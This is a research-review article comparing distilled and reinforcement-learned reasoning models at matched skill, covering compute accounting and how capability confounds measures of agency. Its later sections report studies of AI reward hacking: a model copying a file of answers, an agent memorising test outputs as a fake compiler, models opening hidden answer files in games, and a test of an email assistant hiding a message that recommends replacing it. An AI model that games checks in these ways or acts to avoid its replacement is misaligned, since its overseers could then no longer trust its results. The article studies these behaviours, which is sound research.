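# Capability-matched comparisons of distilled and reinforcement-learned reasoning models

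## Two ways of training a reasoning model, and what agency means here

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models in two main ways. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce reasoning traces written by a stronger teacher model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR, or RL for short), the model writes its own answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. Researchers want to know whether RL makes a model more agentic, meaning more inclined to pursue an outcome by persisting, working around obstacles and choosing actions for their effect on the result. Comparing two finished models cannot answer this question, because one is usually better at the tasks than the other, and skill alone changes how agentic a model looks. A capability-matched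 comparison compares the two models at the same measured level of skill.

### What each method changes in the model

Both methods start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek applied both methods to the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The company trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, coding and science problems. It trained the other, without any RL, to reproduce 800,000 samples that it had generated with its much larger reasoning model, R1.

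A problem from the same paper shows what happens inside each arm. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. If a is 3, the only solution is x = 1. The obvious method, squaring both sides twice, produces a fourth-degree equation with three roots that do not solve the original. The four roots add up to 0, so a model that doesn't discard those three will answer 0 instead of 1.

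In distillation the teacher has already written out a solution that ends in 1. The student receives the problem and the teacher's text, and training adjusts the student's weights so that each token of that text becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{distill}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_T}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

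Here x is a problem drawn from a collection D, and y is a complete response, including both the trace and the answer. The teacher is π_T, and y ∼ π_T means that the teacher generated the response. The student is π, and π(y | x) is the probability that the student would generate exactly y when given x. The 𝔼 denotes an average over problems and responses. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign ensures that the loss is never negative. The loss shrinks as the student assigns a higher probability to the teacher's text. The formula does not account for whether the answer is correct, so if the teacher had answered 0 and nobody had filtered out that trace, the student would have learned the mistake just as readily.

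In RL the model attempts the problem itself, several times over. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each problem when it trained R1-Zero, its model that learned to reason by RL alone. Suppose four of them end in 1 and twelve in 0. The checker gives the correct ones a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0. Each response then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In this case the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the resulting loss in a form that lines up with the one for imitation:

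$$L_{\text{RL}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The responses now come from π, the model being trained, instead of from a teacher. The objective also weights each response by its advantage A(x, y), so training makes the four correct responses more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable. Distillation has no equivalent way to make wrong responses less probable, but its training signal is much richer because the teacher's text provides a target for every token, while RL provides one reward for a whole response that may be thousands of tokens long.

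DeepSeek's actual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), adds a limit on how much one update can change the probabilities and a small penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. Neither addition changes the basic logic. If all the responses in a group are wrong, every advantage is still zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that the update then depends only on the easier problems in the batch, which can make a rare correct answer to the hard problem even rarer.

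An intermediate version of R1-Zero reached the fourth-degree equation in the problem above, broke off with "Wait, wait", and began the derivation again. Its RL training included no example solutions in which the writer does this. The habit presumably spread because responses that contained it ended in correct answers more often. A student distilled from such a model will also write "wait" and start again, but it learned to do so from teacher traces that contain the word in similar places. The contrast is not entirely clean, because RL built on reasoning text that the base model had already seen. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that its pre-training data contained a good deal of such text, including web pages with answers written by other companies' models.

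A comparison could also include hybrid methods. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes one that trains on the student's own samples, as RL does, but uses the token-by-token signal of imitation. Many released models also mix the methods. R1 went through alternating rounds of supervised training and RL, so "the RL model" in a comparison has sometimes also had a good deal of imitation training.

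### How researchers track skill during training

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Testing a series of checkpoints gives a learning curve. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over its training.

Those percentages are pass@1 scores, meaning the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in the test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model gets right once in a hundred tries therefore has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%.

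Kim and colleagues use "capability" to mean pass@k, which is narrower than the usual sense of whatever a model can do when asked directly. RL raised pass@1 in their small models without raising pass@k at large k. Distillation also raised pass@1, but it raised pass@k only when the teacher's traces brought in knowledge that the base model lacked. They call the comparison of the two methods "apples-to-oranges" because RL works with what the base model already has, while a teacher adds something from outside. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) had reported a similar pattern in 7-billion-parameter models, with the distilled model's pass@k curve above the base model's throughout. Whether RL is limited in this way is still disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites later work in which longer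 and more carefully controlled RL did extend what a model could solve.

### Why RL might produce more agency, and why it might not

The argument that it does starts from the advantage term. In RL, the result of a response feeds back into the weights, and any means that led to a reward becomes more likely, whether or not anyone demonstrated or intended it. Distillation never updates the student on the results of its own responses. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), argues more generally that most RL draws its competence from consequences, while imitation draws it from the people or systems it copies. An earlier post, *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, argues that agents trained by imitating behaviour are safer than agents from other kinds of RL, though less capable. *Superintelligent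 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, and typically becomes so through instruction tuning and RL from human feedback. That last claim only partly supports the argument, since instruction tuning is usually a form of supervised imitation.

One objection is that a reward for correct sums need not teach a model to pursue outcomes in general. A commenter under the post on ruthless ASI gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer, which played to win but never tried to bribe a judge, because its calculations covered only the board. Some evidence suggests that RL does affect behavior beyond the training tasks, but unevenly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models before and after RL that relied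 heavily on mathematics and coding problems. It measures how often each model scored well through an action that the task's designers had not intended. The rate rose by an average of 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. The models had also become more skilled, which may explain part of either increase.

The opposing expectation is that a student that imitates an agentic teacher well will itself be agentic. If the teacher usually tries another approach after a failed step, a student that predicts the teacher's text well must predict another attempt, and it will make one when it writes on its own. A commenter on a post by gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, takes an intermediate position, arguing that imitation yields less goal-directedness than RL on the model's own samples, but still some, because the model "needs to simulate a goal-directed agent" to predict such an agent's text.

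Imitation can transfer much of what a model learns through RL. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers, and its score on a mathematics test barely changed, from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they used answers from an RL-trained version of the same model instead, the score rose to 74.2%, close to the RL-trained model's 74.8%. These scores measure skill, and agency might not transfer as well. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence about agency. It describes models that did not learn to cheat on a number puzzle under RL alone, but did so when RL followed distillation on about 15,600 samples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. So imitating a few examples can give a model a disposition to pursue the score, although in this case RL was needed to bring it out.

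The two expectations differ most clearly when a student meets an obstacle unlike any in its training traces. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents as systems whose outputs are "moved by reasons", in contrast to systems whose output merely happens to suit some result. A student that has copied only the wording of persistence should falter at such an obstacle, while one that has learned how the teacher selects actions should adapt. We can't tell from the two loss functions which kind of student distillation produces, so finding out requires behavioural tests.

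### Capability, propensity and agency

Such tests need to separate capability from propensity, a distinction evaluators have only recently begun to formalise. Capability, or skill, is what a model can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes propensity as what a model tends to do. More exactly, propensity is how often a model does something when it has the ability and opportunity to do it. The ability condition matters because a model that cannot find a loophole gives no evidence of whether it is inclined to use one.

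Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) add in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more capability never hurts performance on a task, while a propensity can be too weak or too strong. For example, a model with too little persistence abandons solvable problems, and one with too much keeps working on impossible ones. They also argue that existing tests often mix propensity up with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty. To avoid this, they wrote questions so easy that ability would hardly affect the answer.

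Agency here means the tendency to pursue an outcome by persisting, working around obstacles and choosing means by their effect on the result. The definition concerns only behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the same approach, using the example of a chess program that reliably heads for checkmate whatever its opponent does. Calling this agency doesn't require assuming that the program wants to win.

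No instrument measures agency directly, so researchers use stand-ins. The most common is the exploit rate, which is how often a model engages in specification gaming (also known as reward hacking), scoring well through an action the task's designer did not intend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a typical case in which a model had to filter a 50-megabyte log file for certain entries, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 used only two calls, because it listed the contents of the task folder, found a file that already contained the answers, and copied them. This kind of exploit does involve choosing an action for its effect on the score, but it is also undesirable, and a model could be highly agentic without ever doing it.

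*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses two other stand-ins. The first is persistence after a setback. A model has to stack 15 simulated blocks, the tower collapses partway, and the experimenters record whether the model rebuilds it or gives up. The second is the use of available skill, which compares a model's performance on a task with the performance predicted from its results on the separate parts. Most models in the study estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. The experimenters ran these tests on ordinary chat models in March and April 2025. Reasoning models were hard to test in the same set-up because they kept making up the environment's replies.

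Skill confounds behavioural measures of this sort. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal, and that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. The problem is acute for distilled and RL-trained models because the two methods rarely produce equal skill. In DeepSeek-AI's experiment with the shared 32-billion-parameter base, the distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and the RL-trained model scored 47.0%. If one of them also gave up sooner after a setback, that alone would not show whether the training method or the gap in skill was responsible.

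The same doubt applies to Thaman's comparison of two models trained from the same base. Thaman measured an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which had mainly supervised training after pre-training, and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which had RL. Thaman asks whether RL increases reward hacking or merely accompanies other changes, such as a change in capability. To attribute a behavioural difference to the training method, an experimenter has to hold something else equal. This could be training compute, benchmark score, success rate on the task where the behaviour appears, or the point each model has reached on its learning curve. These choices can pair different checkpoints of the same two models, and so can give different answers about which method produces more agency.

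## What equal training compute does and does not equalise

Training compute is the most obvious thing to hold equal, since developers already budget for it. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications performed during training, and call two arms of a comparison compute-matched when both have used the same number. But a distilled model gets part of its skill from a teacher model, and its total changes a great deal depending on whether the teacher's operations count. Even after researchers settle that question, two arms with the same compute can differ widely in accuracy.

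### Counting the operations

Each of a model's N parameters is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token the model processes, so a forward pass over D tokens takes about 2ND FLOPs. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about 4ND FLOPs. Training a student to imitate D tokens of a teacher's text therefore takes about 6ND FLOPs. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, such as DeepSeek's R1, N is the number of active parameters.

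RL uses more compute per token because the model has to generate the text it trains on. For a model with N parameters, generating D tokens takes 2ND FLOPs and training on them takes 6ND, for a total of 8ND. If the algorithm includes a penalty on KL divergence, as DeepSeek's does, a frozen reference copy of the model must also process every response, which raises the total to about 10ND.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, give a worked example. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which in this case means distillation on traces from R1.) They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two stages, first by distillation and then by RL without a reference copy. In the first stage the model went three times through 46,000 traces with an average length of 4,200 tokens:

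$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 4{,}200 \times 46{,}000 \times 3 \approx 2.43 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOPs}$$

The second stage had 50 steps. In each step the model wrote 8 responses to each of 128 problems, again with an average length of 4,200 tokens:

$$8 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 4{,}200 \times 8 \times 128 \times 50 \approx 1.20 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOPs}$$

One RL step therefore uses about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOPs, and the whole distillation stage uses as much compute as 101 steps. A researcher could use this ratio to give two separate arms equal compute, but only for responses of this length. The responses were long partly because the model had already picked up R1's wordy style. Limozin and colleagues also estimated the compute for a rival method, in which the model's own responses averaged 2,200 tokens. At that length, the same budget would cover about 190 steps. Response length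 also drifts during training, and in a longer RL run of 500 steps it fell from about 5,000 tokens to about 3,700. An experimenter who wants equal compute has to count tokens as the model generates them, because fixing the number of steps in advance could leave the arms with quite different amounts of compute.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the 2N shortcut for small models with long inputs because it leaves out much of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. That compute grows with the length of the text. Reasoning traces are long, so the shortcut will tend to understate the compute they require.

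FLOPs are also an imperfect guide to time and money. A model generates tokens one after another but can process a finished text in parallel, so generating text can take much longer than processing it for the same number of FLOPs. Two arms with equal FLOPs may therefore have used quite different amounts of GPU time.

### Adding the teacher's compute

The figure of 2.43 × 10^19 covers only the student's training. R1 first had to write the traces, about 1.9 × 10^8 tokens in all. It has 37 billion active parameters, so this took about

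$$2 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (1.9 \times 10^8) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOPs}$$

Writing the 46,000 traces took more than half as much compute as training the student. That figure is a minimum, because R1 also wrote the rejected traces. The compilers started with a larger collection covering about 220,000 problems and removed every trace that was wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens.

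Training the teacher to reason also took compute. DeepSeek drew R1's first reasoning examples from R1-Zero, which it had trained by RL alone, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this run had 10,400 steps of 512 responses each. If those responses averaged only 1,000 tokens, a deliberately low guess, the run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. The table shows how each addition to the 7-billion-parameter student's training compute changes the length of the RL run that would match it.

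| Costs included in the distilled arm | Total FLOPs | RL steps at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 2.4 × 10^19 | 101 |
| Also generating the 46,000 traces | 3.9 × 10^19 | 160 |
| Also R1-Zero's RL, at 1,000 tokens per response | 2.0 × 10^21 | about 8,300 |

The same distilled model could thus be compute-matched with a model that has barely begun RL or with one near the end of a very long run. The last row still omits the later rounds of R1's training and the pretraining of R1's base model. The compute for the student's own pretraining cancels out because both arms start from the same base.

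Busbridge and colleagues build the choice into their cost formula. In slightly simplified notation it is:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)\big(\delta_{\text{use}}\,D_S + \delta_{\text{train}}\,3D_T\big)$$

F(N) is the cost of a forward pass per token, which is close to 2N. The student has N_S parameters and learns from D_S tokens, and the teacher has N_T parameters and learned from D_T tokens. The two δ terms work as switches with a value of 0 or 1. With both at 0, the teacher is free, as it is for someone who downloads a published set of traces. Setting δ_use to 1 adds the cost of running a teacher that already exists. Setting δ_train to 1 adds the cost of training it, and with both at 1 a single student bears the whole expense. (In the example above the teacher wrote each trace once and the student read it three times, so the running cost applies to the 1.9 × 10^8 distinct tokens.)

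Whether the teacher's compute is counted can change a conclusion about efficiency by a factor of three. Thinking Machines wanted to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to about 70%. It had already distilled the model on 400,000 prompts, using 3.8 × 10^20 FLOPs for the student and 8.5 × 10^20 for the teacher. By extrapolation, continuing to 2 million prompts would reach the target with another 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPs for the student and 3.4 × 10^21 for the teacher. On-policy distillation, a hybrid method in which a teacher grades the student's own text token by token, reached the target with about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOPs for both together. That is a ninefold reduction if the additional traces already existed and about a thirtyfold reduction if a teacher still had to write them. Thinking Machines adds that the ninefold reduction in FLOPs would be closer to eighteenfold in GPU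 time, because the teacher can grade a whole text in parallel.

### Similar costs, different accuracy

A FLOP count doesn't determine accuracy even within one method. Limozin and colleagues discovered that DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had contained a bug since September 2024. To save memory, training software often divides a batch of examples into smaller groups and adds up the weight corrections computed from each group. In certain configurations, DeepSpeed applied only the first group's corrections. The GPUs still processed every group, so the bug didn't change the FLOP count. This bug and a smaller one in a second library together lowered a distilled model's average over six benchmarks from 54.0 to 48.3. Different settings for the learning rate and batch size, with no bug involved, made a difference of 5.5 points.

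Several research groups had reported that new training methods beat distillation followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues trace much of that advantage to baselines weakened in these ways. A comparison of distillation with RL could have the same flaw, and careful accounting of compute would not reveal it.

The gap between distillation and reinforcement learning can be large. DeepSeek trained two models from the same 32-billion-parameter base, one with each method, and the distilled model scored higher on every test in the comparison.

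| Benchmark | Distilled | RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), pass@1 | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems), pass@1 | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions), pass@1 | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), pass@1 | 57.2% | 40.2% |

DeepSeek did not match the two arms on compute, but the training details in *DeepSeek-R1* allow a rough estimate. The distilled model made two or three passes over 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, which comes to between 1.7 × 10^21 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOPs. The RL arm generated 512 responses in each of more than 10,000 steps and used a reference copy of the model. It would have used as much compute as the distilled arm if its responses averaged about 1,000 to 1,500 tokens. They were probably longer, since the limit was 32,768 tokens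 and this kind of training tends to produce long reasoning. At an average of 5,000 tokens, the RL arm would have used three to five times as much compute as the distilled arm, yet the distilled model was more accurate.

If the teacher's compute is counted, the distilled arm probably used more compute than the RL arm, not less. R1-Zero's run had about as many steps as the 32-billion-parameter RL run and the same number of responses per step, in a model with slightly more active parameters. If its responses were at least as long, that run alone used as much compute as the entire RL arm. DeepSeek reports 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for training R1, and only 5,000 for creating the data used in supervised training. Which arm used more compute therefore probably depends on whether the teacher is counted, but the gap of 25.6 points on AIME is the same either way.

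Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, obtained a similar result with far less data. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one solution to each, and trained Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model that DeepSeek had used, on the solutions for five passes. They did not remove wrong solutions, which were about 15% of the total. The trained model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.8% for the base model. Other groups had already trained the same base by RL alone (the "zero-RL" of the title), and Hu and colleagues tested three of those models. The best on AIME 2024 was DAPO-32B, which had trained on 17,000 problems and scored 50.6%. The other two scored 41.9% and 27.3%.

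The number of training examples is a poor measure of the resources each method uses, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because each of the 920 distillation examples contains a full solution from R1. An RL problem comes with only a final answer, but the model attempts it many times. GPU time is a better measure. The distillation run took at most 16 GPUs for roughly three hours, or about 50 GPU-hours, while zero-RL at this scale typically takes more than 64 GPUs for more than 48 hours, or over 3,000 GPU-hours. The distillation figure excludes the teacher's compute.

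Some of the accuracy gap may also have little to do with reasoning. DAPO-32B scored 68.0% on the MATH-500 problems, slightly below the base model. All the answers in its RL training data were integers, and it sometimes worked out a fraction correctly but then gave an integer as its final answer.

Other experiments have had the opposite result. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used the same questions for distillation and RL. The teacher was modest, usually a 14-billion-parameter model that had itself been trained with RL. RL beat distillation for every student but one.

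Distillation can make a model worse. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by much stronger reasoning models. Earlier work had used these solutions to improve models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. But after training on R1's solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.4% to 40.8% on a mathematics test and from 25.8% to 12.1% on GPQA. A 3-billion-parameter model's score barely changed in mathematics and fell from 36.9% to 28.8% on GPQA.

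In one comparison, equal compute might have produced nearly equal scores. The Qwen developers used 17,920 GPU-hours of RL to bring an already distilled 8-billion-parameter model to 67.6% on AIME 2024. Thinking Machines estimated that using about the same compute for further distillation would have brought a similar model to roughly 70%. That estimate relies on an extrapolated learning curve and on assumptions about hardware. Even if it is right, the near tie looks like a coincidence given the other results.

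### Why either method can come out ahead

Busbridge and colleagues offer the most systematic account of when a teacher is worth having. Their evidence is indirect in two ways. They compare distillation with ordinary supervised pretraining instead of RL, and their students learn from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities instead of from written traces. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the student's loss, meaning its average error in predicting text:

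$$L_S = L_T + g(L_T, \tilde{L}_S)\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on L̃_S, the loss the student would have reached without a teacher. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises g, because a very capable teacher is harder for a small student to imitate. Past a certain point the second effect outweighs the first and a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap.

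The formula also implies that distillation's advantage depends on the size of the training budget and whether it includes the teacher's training. If the teacher's training is excluded, distillation gives the better student when data or compute is limited. With enough of either, a student that learns directly catches up, though larger students need more to do so. If the budget must also cover training a teacher for a single student, direct learning always gives the better result, so distillation makes sense only if the teacher will have other uses.

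The conflicting results for reasoning models are reasonably consistent with this picture, though nobody has fitted such a formula to a comparison with RL. In the experiments by DeepSeek and by Hu and colleagues, the teacher was very strong and the student was large enough to imitate it. Javaheri and colleagues used a much weaker teacher, so their student had less to gain from imitation. The students in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues were probably too small to learn well from their teachers' traces.

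The return on RL compute varies as well, mainly with the model's starting point. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but each response still uses the full 8ND of compute. Zhang and colleagues found that a small model failed all eight attempts on nearly half of the 256 problems in a batch. Similarly, in DeepSeek's early work, RL on 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models failed to produce meaningful gains on AIME. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models of 32 billion parameters and above.

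Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this dependence in chess, where it was feasible to train many models from scratch. Each model learned first from human games, then from artificial reasoning traces, and finally by RL on puzzles. For a given amount of RL compute, a model's loss at the end of pretraining predicted its final score. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster under RL. When total compute was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. The best share for RL grew with total compute, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

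These shares apply to pass@1. On pass@16, RL added little in the larger models, and the same compute often helped more when used for pretraining. So which arm uses compute better can depend on the accuracy measure as well as the models. Shen and colleagues found the same dependence on pretraining in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, which suggests that it isn't specific to chess.

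### Deciding which method to buy

Compute matching is the right design for choosing the best model within a fixed budget. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) studied such a decision. They had one teacher answer every prompt twice, once with a reasoning trace and once without, and trained students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one version or the other. Among students of equal size, those trained on reasoning traces did better in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics questions, for instance, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 55.4% with traces and 39.9% without.

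However, the traces made the training texts 5 to 20 times longer, and the same compute could have trained a larger student on short answers. At equal training compute, the larger student was usually the better choice. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces while using a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning traces became competitive mainly on open-ended tasks and in students of 7 billion parameters or more. The study compares two forms of distillation, so it gives no direct evidence about RL, but it does show that holding compute equal instead of model size can reverse a ranking.

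A buyer also has to consider the cost of running the model. Boizard and colleagues found that students trained on traces wrote answers 7 to 15 times longer than students of the same size trained without them. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the distilled model used an average of 13,975 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, while DAPO-32B used 7,916. Equal training compute would not have removed this difference, which adds to the running cost each time the model is used.

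Whether a buyer should count the teacher's training depends on whether the buyer would have to pay for it. A company that can use an existing teacher, or a published set of traces, should leave it out. A company that would have to train a teacher for one student should count everything, and may well do better to spend the money on the student directly. Many buyers will want both distillation and RL. In the experiment by Limozin and colleagues, distillation alone gave an average of 52.2 on six mathematics benchmarks, and 50 steps of RL at a raised learning rate brought it to 55.6. The standard 500-step run reached 57.0, so ten times as much RL compute added only another 1.4 points.

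A buyer can use an equal-compute comparison to find out which method produces the more agentic model for a given price, if they don't mind whether the agency comes from the training method or from greater skill. Equal compute can leave one model far more skilled than the other, so a researcher who wants to separate those two causes needs a different comparison.

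## How a difference in skill can look like a difference in agency

Training can change how often a model exploits loopholes in two ways. It can change the model's propensity, making it more inclined to use the loopholes it finds. It can also make the model more skilled, which can change the exploit rate even if propensity stays the same. A more skilled model reaches loopholes it used to miss, which can raise the rate, but it also gets stuck less often, which can lower it. A difference in exploit rate between two models therefore doesn't reveal whether propensity or skill produced it. Researchers can't simply guess at a correction for skill either, because its effect could go in either direction.

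### Opportunity and need

Exploiting a loophole takes two steps. The model has to reach the loophole, for example by opening the right file or working out what an automatic checker fails to check, and then it has to use it:

$$P(\text{exploit}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{reach})$$

The last term, the chance that a model uses a loophole it has reached, is the propensity researchers want to compare. Two models can have the same propensity but different exploit rates. Suppose both use 25% of the loopholes they reach. If the weaker model reaches a loophole in 40% of tasks and the stronger model in 80%, their exploit rates are 10% and 20%. The stronger model looks twice as inclined to exploit loopholes, but the difference arises only because it reaches them twice as often.

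Skill can also lower the exploit rate, because a model that can solve a task honestly has less need for a loophole. Suppose two models each exploit half of the tasks they can't solve honestly, and none of the others. If one model solves 70% of tasks honestly, it exploits half of the remaining 30%, so its exploit rate is 15%. If the other solves 40% honestly, its exploit rate is 30%. The weaker model looks twice as inclined to exploit, although both follow the same rule.

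Real models are probably subject to both effects, which can cancel out or hide a real difference in propensity.

| What differs between the models | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity only | 40% × 25% = 10% | 80% × 25% = 20% |
| Need only | 60% × 50% = 30% | 30% × 50% = 15% |
| Opportunity and need | 40% × 60% × 50% = 12% | 80% × 30% × 50% = 12% |
| Opportunity and propensity | 40% × 50% = 20% | 80% × 25% = 20% |

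When opportunity and need both differ, skill seems to make no difference in this example. The calculation assumes that loopholes are as easy to reach in tasks the model can't solve as in the rest. When opportunity and propensity differ, the weaker model has twice the propensity to use a loophole, but the two exploit rates are identical, so equal exploit rates don't show equal propensity.

Skill also confounds measures of persistence. A model that can't think of a second approach will stop after its first one fails, even if it is inclined to continue. If a model succeeds on its first attempt, the result gives no evidence about its persistence.

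### Evidence for both effects

Thaman's benchmark directly tests the effect of opportunity. Thaman ran the models on both the ordinary tasks and a hardened version with strict checks on the output and no access to the grader's files. Across 13 models, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% in the hardened version, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Because the models were the same in both conditions, differences in their training can't explain the fall.

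In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the opportunity to cheat more gradually. They planted loopholes in text versions of games such as Wordle, including a file that contained the answer. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest level, the file was encrypted and its key was in a separate folder among many decoys. Models cheated less often as the loophole became harder to reach.

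These experiments changed the task, but changing the model can have a similar effect. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models in one coding environment cheated visibly only above a certain size. Every model that visibly cheated also showed, under direct probing, some grasp of what the automatic checker would accept and how to exploit it. A smaller model that did not visibly cheat may simply have failed to see the loophole.

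Roth and colleagues also tested whether models cheat more when a game is harder to win fairly. They made three games harder in five steps, by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Every version had the same kinds of loophole. Five models played each version ten times, and in most cases their cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Pressure in the prompt had much less effect. Telling models that their existence depended on winning hardly changed the cheating rate, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated somewhat less.

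*Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for the source of this effect inside the models. Without using examples of cheating, it identifies a pattern of internal activity that indicates a task is going badly. The pattern was stronger, on average, before a model cheated and weaker afterwards. Adding it to a Qwen model raised the rate of cheating, and subtracting a small amount cut the rate from 97% to 39%. The pattern also grew stronger before cheating in Google's Gemma. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, however, it marked failing runs but did not distinguish the ones that ended in cheating. Failure may therefore make cheating more likely in some models than in others.

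A poor measure can also make a lack of skill look like cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build large programs such as databases and compilers. The agents could see tests of each feature, but not a second set that tested the features in combination. Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, had larger gaps.

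Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap mostly reflects how many hidden tests a model failed. If two models both pass 98% of the visible tests, and one passes 85% of the hidden tests while the other passes 60%, their gaps are 13 and 38 points. The apparent effect of need may therefore be a difference in skill. The gap alone can't distinguish cheating from incompetence, because an agent that tried honestly to connect the parts of a database and failed would get the same score as one that had cheated. Some agents clearly did cheat. One wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised answers to the tests.

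Roth and colleagues avoid most of this problem by recording specific actions, such as opening the hidden answer file, and separately reporting how often a model wins without cheating. They acknowledge that a model might still open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model might trigger a planted bug by accident.

### Four models before and after reinforcement learning

The broadest evidence that RL increases exploitation comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who built eight settings with a loophole in each. In a sales setting, the model can meet its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a data-entry setting, one task file is empty, but the checking script tests only the answer's format, so an invented answer passes. Two programming settings, one easy and one hard, include a unit test that expects the wrong output. In two multiple-choice settings, the prompt states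 that a wrong or unethical option will score well. The last two settings test whether a customer-service agent withholds a feedback link from angry customers, and whether an email assistant hides a message that recommends replacing the assistant.

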